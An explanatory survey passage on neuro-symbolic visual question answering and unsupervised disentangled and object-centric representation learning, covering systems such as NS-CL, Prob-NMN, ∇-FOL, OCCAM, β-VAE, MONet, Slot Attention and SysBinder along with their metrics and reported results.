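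More annotation does not always improve accuracy. On the Minecraft scenes, NS-CL answered 93.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.7% for NS-VQA, which was trained on labelled objects and programs. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* attributes the gap to objects that partly hide one another. They often made the detector's boxes inaccurate, so some boxes were matched to the wrong labels when NS-VQA was trained. On VQS, a set of questions about real photographs, NS-CL chose the right answer from 18 candidates 44.3% of the time, compared with 46.2% for MAC. An existing grammar parser supplied NS-CL's programs for VQS.

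A person can still use NS-CL's trace to find an error. In one failure, on a question about a big box left of the blue metal cylinder, execution stopped at the first step because no object matched "blue metal cylinder". The system's description of the cylinder listed its material as rubber, so the mistake was in that one concept. Errors are much harder to notice when the answer is right. In a VQS example, NS-CL correctly answered a question about a cake even though its mask was on a dish.

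Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, found this to be common in one group of difficult cases. They compared two kinds of system, one using perception networks trained through a program and the other using large pretrained models prompted for the symbols. Among the CLEVR questions that only the first system got right, its symbols matched the true ones just 14% of the time. This is not an estimate for CLEVR as a whole, because it leaves out the questions that the second system also got right.

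### Treating the program as a hidden variable

Vedantam, Desai and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering*, kept a small number of annotated programs and tried to learn more from the questions that have none. Their system, Prob-NMN, treats the program as a latent variable, meaning something that the data does not show and the model has to infer. It assumes that a program *z* comes first, that the question *x* is one way of wording it, and that the answer *a* comes from running it on the image *i*:

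*p*(*x*, *z*, *a* | *i*) = *p*(*z*) *p*(*x* | *z*) *p*(*a* | *z*, *i*)

In this model the question can affect the answer only through the program, which matters for interpretability. An earlier network let the words of the question influence the individual steps. It answered 96% of the questions in SHAPES, a small dataset of yes/no questions about simple figures, without any annotated programs. According to Vedantam and colleagues, however, information from the question reached the answer without passing through the program, so the program no longer explained the answer.

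A separate network *q*(*z* | *x*) guesses the program from the question. For questions without an annotated program, training maximises

𝔼[log *p*(*x* | *z*) − β log *q*(*z* | *x*) + β log *p*(*z*)], with *z* drawn from *q*(*z* | *x*)

The first term is high when another network can reconstruct the question from the program, so the program has to keep the question's content. The middle term discourages *q* from settling on a single program too early. The last term is high when the program looks valid. With β = 1, the expression is a lower bound on log *p*(*x*), the standard objective for models with latent variables. Prob-NMN uses β = 0.1, so the bound is no longer guaranteed.

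β made a large difference on SHAPES when 10% of the questions had annotated programs. With β = 1, the model reconstructed only 9% of the questions, compared with 84% at β = 0.1. With β = 0, it reconstructed 94%, but the share of correct programs in this stage fell from 60% to 23%. The model had encoded the questions in its own code instead of the language of programs, which makes the trace less useful to a reader.

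Prob-NMN first learns to link questions and programs without images, then learns to run the programs, and finally trains everything together with the answers included. On CLEVR it had 1,000 questions with programs, about one in 700. Vedantam and colleagues compared it with the training method of IEP, the earlier model that writes its own programs:

| CLEVR, 1,000 annotated questions | IEP's method | Prob-NMN |
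|---|---|---|
| Programs exactly right | 63.1% | 93.9% |
| Answers right (validation) | 79.4% | 95.5% |
| Answers right (test, best run) | 75.7% | 97.7% |

The first two rows are averages over the best 15 of 20 runs, and the share of correct programs still varied by about nine points between runs. Prob-NMN also had more help than the figure of 1,000 suggests, because it learned what a valid program looks like, *p*(*z*), from all the programs in CLEVR's training set, without their questions. For SHAPES, it learned this from 1,848 programs generated from the rules of the program language, which takes less work, so the full set of CLEVR programs may not be necessary.

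On SHAPES, with annotated programs for 15% of the questions, IEP's method produced no correct programs but still answered 61% of the test questions correctly.

Prob-NMN's programs are as readable as NS-VQA's, but the computation behind each step is harder to read. Each symbol, such as find[green], stands for a small neural network that works on image features and can pass a map of relevant regions to the next step. The name describes what the network is supposed to do, but the network is trained only to help produce correct answers, so a person would have to compare its maps with many images to check that it looks for green things.

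### Working backwards from an answer

Because Prob-NMN is a probability model, one can also fix the image and the answer and ask which programs would lead from one to the other. Vedantam and colleagues draw programs from *p*(*z*), run them on the image, and keep those that return the chosen answer. This amounts to sampling from

*p*(*z* | *a*, *i*) ∝ *p*(*z*) *p*(*a* | *z*, *i*)

They use the samples to test whether the reasoning is coherent and sensitive. It is coherent if programs that lead to the same answer are consistent with one another, and sensitive if changing the answer changes the programs meaningfully. For the example scene, programs that lead to "yes" might check whether there is a red cube and whether something is left of the sphere. If the model also produced "Is there a green cube?", a person would know that something was wrong with "green" or "cube" without having to think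 of that question in advance.

In the published examples, the programs for "yes" agree with one another, and switching to "no" produces programs that do give the answer "no". But the evidence is selected examples rather than a score. The tests also worked less well for other answers. Given the answer "small" for a CLEVR image, the model produced a program about an object in front of a "large brown metal" object, but the scene contained no such object. Vedantam and colleagues suggest this happens because their model chooses programs without regard to the image, whereas people rarely ask about things they cannot see.

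### Rules from first-order logic

NS-CL's use of minimum, maximum and sum is a practical choice, and other rules would also let gradients through. Amizadeh and colleagues derive their rules from probability theory and first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there is". In their system, ∇-FOL, the question "Is there a chair to the left of all other objects?" becomes

∃*X* ∀*Y*: Chair(*X*) ∧ Left(*X*, *Y*)

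In words, there is an *X* such that, for every other object *Y*, *X* is a chair and *X* is left of *Y*. Checking every combination of objects would take too long for formulas with many variables, so ∇-FOL deals with one variable at a time. If *a*ᵢ is the probability that a statement is true of object *i*, then

- "for all objects" has probability ∏ *a*ᵢ
- "for at least one object" has probability 1 − ∏ (1 − *a*ᵢ)
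- "for no object" has probability ∏ (1 − *a*ᵢ)

A filter multiplies probabilities instead of taking the smaller one. With the made-up numbers above, the probability that object 1 is a cube to the left of both other objects is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.77. The other two objects add almost nothing, so the answer to "Is there a cube to the left of all the other objects?" is "yes" with a probability of 0.77.

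∇-FOL converts an open question into a yes/no question about each possible answer and picks the most probable answer. For the colour of the cube left of the blue sphere, its rules give red 0.67 and blue 0.18, whereas NS-CL's rules gave 0.88 and 0.07. The perception and the answer are the same, but the confidence differs. The numbers in a soft trace therefore depend on the designers' rules as well as on the image, and a reader cannot take 0.67 as the chance that the answer is right.

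The products are correct only if the judgements are independent given the image features. Amizadeh and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption, but it can fail. If a detector draws two boxes around one doubtful cube and assigns each a probability of 0.5, the formula gives a 0.75 chance that there is a cube, although the second box adds no evidence. Products also shrink as they get longer. With ten objects and a probability of 0.9 for each "left of", even if an object is certainly a cube and is left of the other nine, its score is only 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. At a threshold of 0.5 the answer would be "no", although every judgement in the trace was correct.

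### Scoring perception and reasoning separately

Amizadeh and colleagues use ∇-FOL, whose logic has no trained parts, to divide the GQA questions by difficulty. When given GQA's own scene graphs, ∇-FOL missed 4% of the questions. Nearly all of these involved mistakes in GQA's graphs or programs, so the logic was rarely at fault. They then replaced the graphs with features from a standard object detector and trained a network to turn these features into probabilities for words such as "chair" or "holding". The network learned only from answers, with the training signal passed back through the logic, but the programs still came from GQA's annotations.

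With this learned perception and the correct programs, accuracy was 51.9%, made up of 65.1% on yes/no questions and 42.7% on open ones. Questions that the system answered correctly count as easy, since simple logic on the detector's features is enough for them. The rest count as hard. Any other model that uses the same features can then be scored on both sets:

| | All questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Errors on easy questions |
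|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 55.4% | 30.5% | 23.7% |
| LXMERT | 61.1% | 38.4% | 17.9% |

LXMERT is an early vision-language model that was trained on a large collection of images and text, and then on GQA. Amizadeh and colleagues take accuracy on the hard questions as a measure of how well a model's reasoning makes up for poor perception, and conclude that LXMERT reasons more effectively than MAC.

"Reasoning" is used very broadly here and includes knowing which answers are usual. On the hard yes/no questions, MAC scored 58.8% and LXMERT 63.0%, while guessing would score about 50%. Errors on the easy questions are better evidence about reasoning, because the features were good enough for plain logic to answer those questions correctly, although some yes/no questions must have ended up in the easy set by luck.

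Amizadeh and colleagues also let ∇-FOL make use of such expectations. A network reads the concepts in the program and adjusts the probabilities after each step:

*C*(α) = *c*α^*a* / (*c*α^*a* + *d*(1 − *c*)(1 − α)^*b*)

With *a* = *b* = *d* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, the probability stays the same. If *c* rises to 0.8, a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.73, but one of 0.02 becomes only 0.08. The adjustment can therefore change the result in a doubtful case, but it can hardly turn a very low probability into a detection. In one example, the detector gave a lamp a low probability because its colour was close to the background's, and the mention of books in the question helped to raise it.

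Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 54.8% when the system also had to write its own programs. But consistency across related questions fell from 87.2% to 84.5%, and errors on the easy questions rose from 2.4% to 6.3%. The trace also became harder to interpret, because the question now affects the probability the system assigns to each property of an object, much as it did when Eiter and colleagues let their solver choose between labels.

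### Finding the concepts in a trained network

NS-CL starts with a list of concept words, and ∇-FOL with the vocabulary of GQA. In *Interpretable Visual Reasoning via Induced Symbolic Space*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to discover the concepts rather than specifying them in advance. Their system, OCCAM, begins as an ordinary neural network that works like MAC, but on one vector per object instead of the whole image. It learns from questions and answers without annotated programs, although it too relies on an existing object detector.

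Once this network is trained, Wang and colleagues look at its attention, the weight it gives each object when it processes a word. For "cube", the weights fall into a high group and a low group, and the objects in the high group are taken to be cubes. Classifiers trained on these groups then give every object a row of ones and zeros, with one entry for each noun or adjective from the questions. The words are compared in pairs:

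θ = Pr(word 1 applies | word 2 applies) + Pr(word 2 applies | word 1 applies)

"Cube" and "block" apply to the same objects, so θ is close to 2 and the method merges them into one concept. "Cube" and "ball" never apply to the same object, so θ is close to 0 and the method treats them as different values of one attribute. For "cube" and "red", θ would be about 0.46 if all eight colours and three shapes were equally common, since a third of red objects would be cubes and an eighth of cubes would be red. On CLEVR, the method recovered the generator's attributes and values perfectly.

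The procedure depends on the words varying independently. In the small example scene, the large objects are exactly the metal ones. If that were true of a whole dataset, θ for "large" and "metal" would be 2, and OCCAM would merge them as synonyms because it has no other information to tell them apart.

To test whether the concepts are sufficient, Wang and colleagues replaced the object vectors with the induced concepts and retrained the reasoning part:

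| | Object vectors | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 98.6% | 97.9% |
| GQA (validation) | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| GQA (test-dev) | 55.6% | 54.2% |

The loss is small on both datasets, but on GQA it is less clear that a person would recognise the concepts. "Yellow" and "orange" were similar enough to form one concept. Colours also do not always exclude each other there, since the sky can be both grey and blue, and a zebra is both black and white. For each of 98 common words, people chose two synonyms and two words with a contrasting meaning. OCCAM's statistics matched their choices for 92% of the synonyms but only 64% of the contrasting words. GQA's concepts also needed graded values instead of ones and zeros, for shades such as light and dark blue. Such values can carry more information than the concepts' names suggest, so the high accuracy does not prove that the named properties alone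 were enough.

OCCAM's trace is in a sense the reverse of Prob-NMN's. On CLEVR, a person can read and correct the table of concepts, but there is no program. The network reasons in eight neural steps, and the trace shows which words and objects received attention at each step, but not what the network did with them. If the cube gets most of the attention at the last step and the answer is "red", a reader has to infer that the network read off the cube's colour, because the trace does not record that operation. On GQA, even the table is hard to use. Wang and colleagues show only the attention in their GQA example because the list of concepts for each object is too long to display.

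## Can a network find the separate factors of a scene without labels?

A network that sees only single, unlabelled images cannot reliably find the factors behind them. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that many different sets of factors explain the same images equally well, so choosing the right set takes information or assumptions beyond the images. A little extra information may be enough, such as pairs of images that differ in only a few respects. But even when a network separates the factors, most methods don't name them. To use a step like `filter_color[red]`, someone still has to work out which part of the representation encodes colour and which value means red.

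### Learning a code by rebuilding the image

Most of this work builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE). An encoder network turns an image *x* into a short code *z*, perhaps ten numbers, and a decoder network tries to rebuild the image from the code. The encoder is deliberately vague. For each number it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. Training maximises

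𝔼[log *p*(*x* | *z*)] − KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)), with *z* drawn from *q*(*z* | *x*)

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the encoder's output *q*(*z* | *x*) with a fixed distribution *p*(*z*), in which all the numbers are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a single number it comes to

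½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

This penalty is 0 if the encoder ignores the image and always gives μ = 0 and σ = 1. Narrowing σ to 0.1 raises it to at least 1.8. The VAE therefore stores a detail only if it improves the picture enough to offset the added penalty.

Nothing in this objective mentions colour or size. Several methods change it in the hope that each factor will end up in a number of its own. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the 2019 paper, compares six of them, including these three:

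| Method | Change to the VAE objective |
|---|---|
| β-VAE | multiplies the KL term by β, usually greater than 1 |
| FactorVAE | subtracts γ KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ ∏ *q*(*z*ⱼ)) |
| DIP-VAE-I | subtracts λ₁ Σ Cov(μᵢ, μⱼ)² over all pairs *i* ≠ *j*, and λ₂ Σ (Var(μᵢ) − 1)² |

In the second row, *q*(*z*) is the distribution of codes over all the images together. It also helps to explain β-VAE, because the average KL term splits into two parts:

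average KL = *I*(*x*; *z*) + KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The first part of the β-VAE penalty is the mutual information between image and code, or how much the code reveals about the image. The second part is small when the numbers in the code are close to independent across all images. Raising β lowers both, so β-VAE encourages independence but also discards information that the decoder could have used.

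FactorVAE penalises only the dependence between the numbers in a code, which is called total correlation. For two numbers that follow a joint bell curve with correlation 0.8, total correlation is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.51. It is 0 when the numbers are independent. FactorVAE estimates total correlation with an extra network that learns to distinguish real codes from codes whose numbers come from different images.

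DIP-VAE uses a simpler penalty that pushes the covariance of every pair of numbers towards 0. Zero covariance is weaker than independence. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, point out that *X* and *X*² can be uncorrelated even though *X* determines *X*².

### Scoring a code

Researchers test these penalties on images whose true factors they know, by comparing those factors with the code. Two of the most common scores for this comparison are the mutual information gap (MIG) and DCI disentanglement.

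For each factor, MIG takes the number in the code that reveals most about it and the number that reveals second most, and subtracts:

MIG = average over factors of (*I*(best number; factor) − *I*(second-best number; factor)) / *H*(factor)

*H* is the factor's entropy, the total amount there is to know about it, so each factor's score lies between 0 and 1.

DCI disentanglement instead scores each number in the code by how few factors it helps predict. A classifier learns to predict the factors from the code, which shows how important each number is for each factor. For a given number, these importances are scaled to shares *p*₁, *p*₂, … that add up to 1. The number's score is 1 − *H*(*p*), with the entropy *H* scaled so that equal shares give a score of 0. The final score is the average over all numbers, with more weight on the important ones.

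Mahon and colleagues use a toy code to show how the scores can go wrong. Each image contains a blue or yellow square or circle, with all four combinations equally common. The code has two binary numbers. The first is 0 for a blue square, 1 for a yellow circle and a coin flip for the other two combinations. The second is always a coin flip.

A guess of the colour from the first number is right 75% of the time, and so is a guess of the shape. The first number therefore carries 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits about each factor. The second number carries no information about either, so the MIG is 0.189. With mutual information as the measure of importance, the DCI disentanglement score is 0, because the first number is equally informative about colour and shape.

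Now suppose the second number improves and predicts shape with 70% accuracy, while still revealing nothing about colour. This is a better code, because one of its numbers is now about shape alone. But that number carries 0.119 bits about shape, so the gap for shape shrinks to 0.189 − 0.119 = 0.07, and the MIG falls:

| | Second number is noise | Second number predicts shape |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.19 | 0.13 |
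| DCI disentanglement | 0 | 0.24 |
| DCI completeness (compactness) | 1 | 0.40 |
| Mahon and colleagues' score | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIG measures compactness, or how many numbers share a factor, whereas DCI disentanglement measures modularity. Mahon and colleagues also object that MIG allows a single number to stand for both colour and shape. Their score assigns a different number to each factor and measures how well that number alone predicts the factor.

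The metrics also disagree about trained networks. Locatello and colleagues show two models that look about equally well separated when one varies the numbers in their representations and watches the picture change. The first scores 0.66 on MIG and 0.77 on DCI disentanglement, and the second scores 0.33 and 0.94, so the two metrics rank the models in opposite orders.

Another flaw, harder to repair, is that a metric that examines one number at a time misses information stored jointly in several. Suppose two numbers in the code are each randomly 0 or 1, but they match whenever the object is red and differ whenever it is blue. Neither reveals the colour alone, but together they determine it. The metric could give a perfect score to a code that stores colour this way as well as in a single number. To look for such hidden copies, Mahon and colleagues remove the number assigned to a factor and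 train a network to predict the factor from the rest. In a β-VAE trained on images of simple 3D shapes, they found most of the information outside the assigned numbers. The whole code gave an accuracy of 99.8%, and removing the assigned number lowered it by only 8 points, while the assigned numbers alone gave 19.9%.

### Two explanations for the same images

The impossibility theorem is easiest to see with two factors. Let *s* be an object's size and *r* its redness, both measured from the average, and let them be independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Some process draws *s* and *r* and renders an image from them. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

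*u* = (*s* + *r*)/√2,  *v* = (*s* − *r*)/√2

These are the mixed numbers *a* and *b* from the first section, rescaled. *u* and *v* each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (Var(*s*) − Var(*r*))/2 = 0, and for joint bell curves zero covariance does mean independence. So *u* and *v* are also independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

A second process could therefore draw *u* and *v* directly, compute *s* = (*u* + *v*)/√2 and *r* = (*u* − *v*)/√2, and render the image. It would produce the same images with the same frequencies, but its basic factors would be *u* and *v*, and raising *u* by 1 would raise both size and redness by 0.71. No method can determine from the images alone which process made them. If a method recovers *s* and *r*, it has separated the factors of the first process but not those of the second, because *s* and *r* each depend equally on *u*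 and *v*.

The theorem extends this to any set of two or more continuous, independent factors. Any such set has infinitely many alternatives with the same distribution, in which every new factor depends on every old one. The factors need not follow bell curves, because one can stretch each factor until it follows one, rotate the set, and undo the stretching.

A similar problem arises with discrete factors, which the theorem does not cover. If red and blue cubes and spheres are equally common, colour and shape behave like two independent coin flips. But the same is true of colour and an invented property that is 1 for red cubes and blue spheres and 0 for the rest. A network therefore cannot tell from image frequencies alone that it should separate out shape rather than the invented property.

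The penalties of FactorVAE and DIP-VAE do not help with the rotation, since *u* and *v* are as independent as *s* and *r*. An inductive bias, meaning a preference built into the method before training, can help. For example, shape may be easier for a network to compute than the invented property. The usual encoder also treats the uncertainty in each number as independent of the others, which can favor some axes over others. Locatello and colleagues do not rule out learning factors without labels in practice, but they argue that success depends on a bias that happens to suit the data, and that researchers should state which bias they use.

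### What happened in 14,000 training runs

In *A Sober Look*, Locatello and colleagues tested how well the usual biases suit the usual data. They trained six methods at six penalty strengths each, with 50 random seeds, on eight datasets. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. Most of the datasets contain simple rendered objects, and one consists of photographs of a robot arm. The true factors are known for every dataset, but the networks never received them.

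On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. No method was consistently best, and a run with a poor setting and a good seed often beat one with a good setting and a bad seed.

One reason may be that most of the penalties apply to the random draws that the decoder receives, whereas users normally take the means μ as the representation. As the penalty in β-VAE grew stronger, the draws became less correlated, as intended, but the means became more correlated. DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the means directly, did not have this problem, though its disentanglement scores were no better overall.

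Good runs proved very difficult to recognise without labels, which makes the wide spread between runs a bigger problem. Neither reconstruction quality nor the size of the penalty consistently predicted disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing the best setting on a dataset with labels and using it elsewhere. With the same dataset and metric but a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a random one 82% of the time. This fell to 60% on a different dataset, and to 53%, barely above chance, when the metric was different too.

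The study fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, so some method might have done better with other settings. But someone without labels would have no way to find those settings.

### Pairs of images

A year later, an overlapping group of researchers found a way around the theorem. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of images in which some factors stay the same and others change, as in two nearby frames of a video. No labels show which factors changed.

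Such pairs distinguish the two worlds in the rotation example. Suppose an object keeps its size, *s* = 1.2, while its redness drops from 0.4 to −1.0. Only one number changes in the original code, but both change in the rotated code, where *u* falls from 1.13 to 0.14 and *v* rises from 0.57 to 1.56. If only one factor changes in each pair, the rotated code must be wrong.

The proof requires continuous, independent factors, unlimited data, and a smooth process that never produces the same image from two different sets of factor values. The number of factors that change within a pair must be known and fixed. The pairs must also vary enough that, for each factor, it is possible to find two pairs in which it is the only factor unchanged within both. If colour and material always changed together, no collection of pairs would separate them.

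The practical method, Ada-GVAE, drops the requirement to know how many factors changed. It encodes both images and computes, for each number in the code, how far apart the two encodings are (again as a KL divergence, δᵢ). It then sets a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest:

τ = ½(max δᵢ + min δᵢ)

If the four divergences were 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 3.00, the threshold would be 1.51. Ada-GVAE would treat the first three numbers in each encoding as shared, replace each with its average across the two encodings, and rebuild both images from the result. Only the fourth number could then account for the difference between the images, so the network learns to encode the changed factor there.

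On five datasets, the models trained on pairs clearly outscored 9,000 models trained on single images. They remained competitive even when Locatello and colleagues used labels to pick the best single-image models. The models that rebuilt the pairs well also tended to be well disentangled, which made good runs easy to recognise.

The result is strong, but software made the pairs by resampling a few known factors and keeping the rest exactly the same. In a real video, the light, the camera and several objects may all change a little between frames, and the method worked better when fewer factors changed. Locatello and colleagues leave tests on data with unknown factors to future work.

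### Scenes with several objects

All of these codes describe a whole image. That works for one object, but a single "colour" entry cannot give the colours of the red cube, the blue cylinder and the blue sphere in the scene. The network first has to divide the scene into objects and give each one a slot, a vector reserved for that object.

Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *MONet*, do this one object at a time. An attention network looks at the image and claims a share α of each pixel for the first slot. The next slot can claim only what is left:

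mask = (what is left) × α,  new remainder = (what is left) × (1 − α)

If the first slot's mask gives a pixel on the cube a weight of 0.9, later slots can share only the remaining 0.1. The last slot gets whatever is left, so the masks always cover the whole image. A single VAE then encodes and rebuilds each masked region in turn, using the same 16 variables for every slot. This gives all objects a common format, much like the columns of a scene table.

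MONet is trained without labels that identify objects. Burgess and colleagues argue that dividing a scene into objects is the easiest way to reconstruct it, and they tested this by supplying masks to a VAE. The VAE reconstructed images of a room much better when it received one true mask per object or surface than when it had to encode the whole image at once. It did worst with masks taken from a different image.

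When MONet learned its own masks, it divided CLEVR scenes into individual objects, even where similar objects overlapped. A model trained on images with at most three objects also worked on images with six. Many of the 16 numbers appeared to control one property each, but Burgess and colleagues judged this by eye, without a disentanglement score.

Slot Attention, from 2020, fills all the slots in parallel. The slots start as random vectors and compete for each part of the image. If *q*ₙ is the query of slot *n* and *k*ₗ describes image patch *l*, the slot's share of that patch is

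*A*ₙₗ = exp(*q*ₙ · *k*ₗ / √*D*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ₘ · *k*ₗ / √*D*)

where *D* is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all the slots. If a patch on the cube matches three slots with scores of 4, 1 and 1, the first slot gets 91% of it. Each slot then updates itself with a weighted average of the patches it has won, and the competition starts again. After a few rounds each slot usually covers one object. But the slot is a single block of numbers, and nothing in the procedure encourages it to keep colour apart from shape.

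*Neural Systematic Binder* (Singh, Kim and Ahn, 2022) adds that missing step. Its system, SysBinder, keeps the competition between slots but divides each slot into 8 or 16 blocks. Each block has its own small updating network, so information about the object reaches the blocks by separate routes. Each block also has a memory of learned prototypes, and after every update the system replaces the block with a weighted mix of them. This limits what a block can express and pushes it to specialise. When Singh and colleagues removed the prototypes, the slots still found the objects and contained as much information, but the factors were much less separate.

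On two variants of CLEVR, SysBinder nearly doubled the disentanglement and compactness scores of earlier methods. It also found factors in CLEVR-Tex, where patterned materials cover the objects and the background, and where Slot Attention failed completely. For example, swapping one block between two objects exchanged their colours without changing the rest of the scene. Part of SysBinder's lead comes from the metric, which counts a whole block as one unit in SysBinder but each single number as a unit in the other systems. When Singh and colleagues gave one competitor equally few units, it still did worse. They describe SysBinder's scores as "still far from perfect".

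### From vectors to symbols

A block is still a vector, but a program needs a definite value to filter by. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) converts each block into such a value by clustering. It runs a trained SysBinder on many unlabelled images, collects the contents of each block, and groups similar ones together. Each group becomes a concept with a label such as A3, meaning the third group in block A. For a new object, the system compares each block with stored examples and assigns the label of the nearest one. This reduces an object's description from 2,048 numbers to at most 16 labels.

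To measure how much this loses, the experiments trained a classifier to name the objects' true properties from either description:

| Labelled objects for training | CLEVR, 2,048 numbers | CLEVR, labels | CLEVR-Easy, 2,048 numbers | CLEVR-Easy, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98.9% | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 93.3% | 94.7% | 91.1% | 95.9% |
| 20 | 79.1% | 88.6% | 64.9% | 94.2% |

The symbols are one or two points worse when there are plenty of labelled objects, but considerably better when there are only 20. A symbolic solver using them completed about half of a set of Sudoku puzzles with objects in place of digits, compared with about 61% for a system trained on labelled attributes.

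However, the concepts correspond only loosely to English words. In one example, a classifier recognised a class of images by five concepts, which a person who looked at examples of each described as "gray", "red or gray", "large", "gray" and "gray". Four blocks carried information about greyness, so the code was not compact, and one concept covered two colours.

Vector symbolic architectures take a different route and keep everything as vectors that behave like symbols. Each role, such as colour, and each filler, such as red, is a long random vector. An operation called circular convolution, written ⊛, binds a role to its filler, and addition combines the pairs:

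cube = COLOUR ⊛ RED + SHAPE ⊛ CUBE + SIZE ⊛ LARGE

Binding the sum to an approximate inverse of COLOUR recovers the colour, RED, plus some noise from the other pairs. The noise is tolerable because random vectors with many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another.

*Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (Korchemnyi, Kovalev and Panov, 2024) trains a network to produce such sums from images. Each training example is a pair of objects that differ in one property. The network encodes both objects, swaps the fillers for that property, and must rebuild each object from the other's altered code. The network learned to edit single properties of objects in CLEVR and dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes. For scenes with several objects, Slot Attention first picks out the object to edit.

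Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, do without the pairs. Their encoder turns an image into one vector, from which the system extracts a filler for each of *m* fixed random roles. It replaces each filler with the nearest entry in a learned list of *k* vectors, binds the roles and fillers together again, and rebuilds the image. They also show that such a code can carry at most

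min(*m* · (*d*/2) · log(1 + 1/*m*), *m* log *k*)

where *d* is the length of the vectors. The first limit comes from the noise between pairs and the second from the length of the list. With ten roles and vectors of 64 numbers, the noise leaves about 4.4 bits per role, enough to tell some 21 values apart, and a longer list of fillers would not raise that limit. Across four datasets, the method had the best overall result on five of six disentanglement measures, typically 5–10% ahead of the next best on the main ones. It works without labels, but the theorem still applies, and Velasquez Olivera and colleagues present the role-filler structure as the inductive bias that makes the difference.

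### Where the names come from

Methods that learn from images alone cannot learn that people call a factor "colour". Even the theorem about pairs guarantees only that each number in the code matches one true factor, in some order and on some scale. For example, size might be the seventh number and run from large to small.

Researchers usually name the factors after training. Burgess and colleagues varied MONet's numbers one at a time, watched how the picture changed and labelled the numbers that seemed to have an obvious meaning. Singh and colleagues clustered the contents of SysBinder's blocks and looked at the objects in each cluster. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues write their vectors as symbols, but a role such as *s*₃ is a random vector and has no meaning until someone examines what it does. Korchemnyi and colleagues do part of the naming in advance, because they must know which property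 differs between two objects to exchange the right filler. This ties each role to a property but doesn't tie the fillers to words such as "red".

*Neural Concept Binder* makes naming a regular part of using the system. A person can ask for examples of a concept, compare two concepts, or see how an object would look with a different one. They can also merge two concepts that both mean purple, or delete concepts that make no sense. With simulated human corrections of this kind, the system solved considerably more of the Sudoku puzzles, especially when there were few examples of each digit. Corrections by GPT-4 also helped when there were few examples, but hurt when there were many, because GPT-4 described the objects inconsistently and removed or merged too many concepts.

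Questions can also supply the names during training. In 2020, Wang, Mao, Gershman and Wu introduced LORL, short for language-mediated, object-centric representation learning. It combines MONet or Slot Attention with concept vectors like those of NS-CL, so the system no longer needs a detector trained on labelled boxes. The slots have to both rebuild the image and help answer questions about it, and errors in the answers change the slots as well as the concept vectors.

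This gives the network information about objects that the image alone may not contain. A network that only reconstructs images could just as well treat a pan's black handle and steel bowl as two objects. Training it to answer "one" to the question "How many pans are there?" favours putting both parts in a single slot. LORL improved how both MONet and Slot Attention divided images of household objects and of chairs. The words in the questions become the names of the concepts, so nobody has to add them later, but the answers are the only check on what those names mean.

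## Do disentangled and object-based representations help a network reason?

A representation can help a network reason without helping a person follow the reasoning. Studies that compare representations mostly test whether they help the network, by measuring its accuracy and how much training it needs. Modest evidence suggests that disentangled codes speed up learning when a network has seen few examples, but other codes catch up as it sees more. Slots make questions easier for a small network to answer, but large language models usually do worse with slots than with the ordinary image features used to compute them.

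### Visual puzzles

The main evidence for disentangled codes comes from the puzzle experiment by van Steenkiste and colleagues. They trained 360 encoders, one for each combination of six kinds of VAE (including β-VAE, FactorVAE and DIP-VAE-I), six penalty strengths, five random seeds and two image sets, one of flat shapes and one of 3D objects.

The puzzles resemble Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known test of human reasoning. A solver sees a three-by-three grid with the last picture missing and chooses it from six candidates. One, two or three factors stay constant within every row, while the others vary. In one published example, the first two rows show that the constant factors are the background colour, the viewing angle and the shape. The answer must therefore match the other two pictures in the third row on these factors, so it is a cylinder against light blue, seen from the same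 angle. The solver needs the first two rows because the pictures in the third might also share an object colour by chance. To make the wrong candidates hard to rule out, the generator starts from the correct answer, changes one of the constant factors and draws new values for the varying ones.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues kept each encoder fixed and gave its codes to ten Wild Relation Networks (WReNs), a design made for such puzzles. For a candidate *a*, a WReN computes

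score(*a*) = *f*(Σ *g*(*e*₁, *e*₂))

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes from the eight given pictures and the candidate. The network *g* compares two pictures, *f* turns the summed comparisons into a score, and the candidate with the highest score becomes the answer. The resulting 3,600 solvers trained for 100,000 steps on 32 new puzzles per step, so they could not succeed by memorising puzzles.

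The experiment compared the solvers' accuracy with five disentanglement scores. Up to about 20,000 training steps, solvers were clearly more accurate when their codes had a high FactorVAE or BetaVAE score. The relation was slightly weaker for DCI disentanglement and fairly weak for MIG and a similar score called SAP, both of which mainly measure compactness. Early accuracy was much less related to how well the decoder could rebuild the image from the code. By 100,000 steps, none of the five scores was strongly related to accuracy, and reconstruction error predicted it better.

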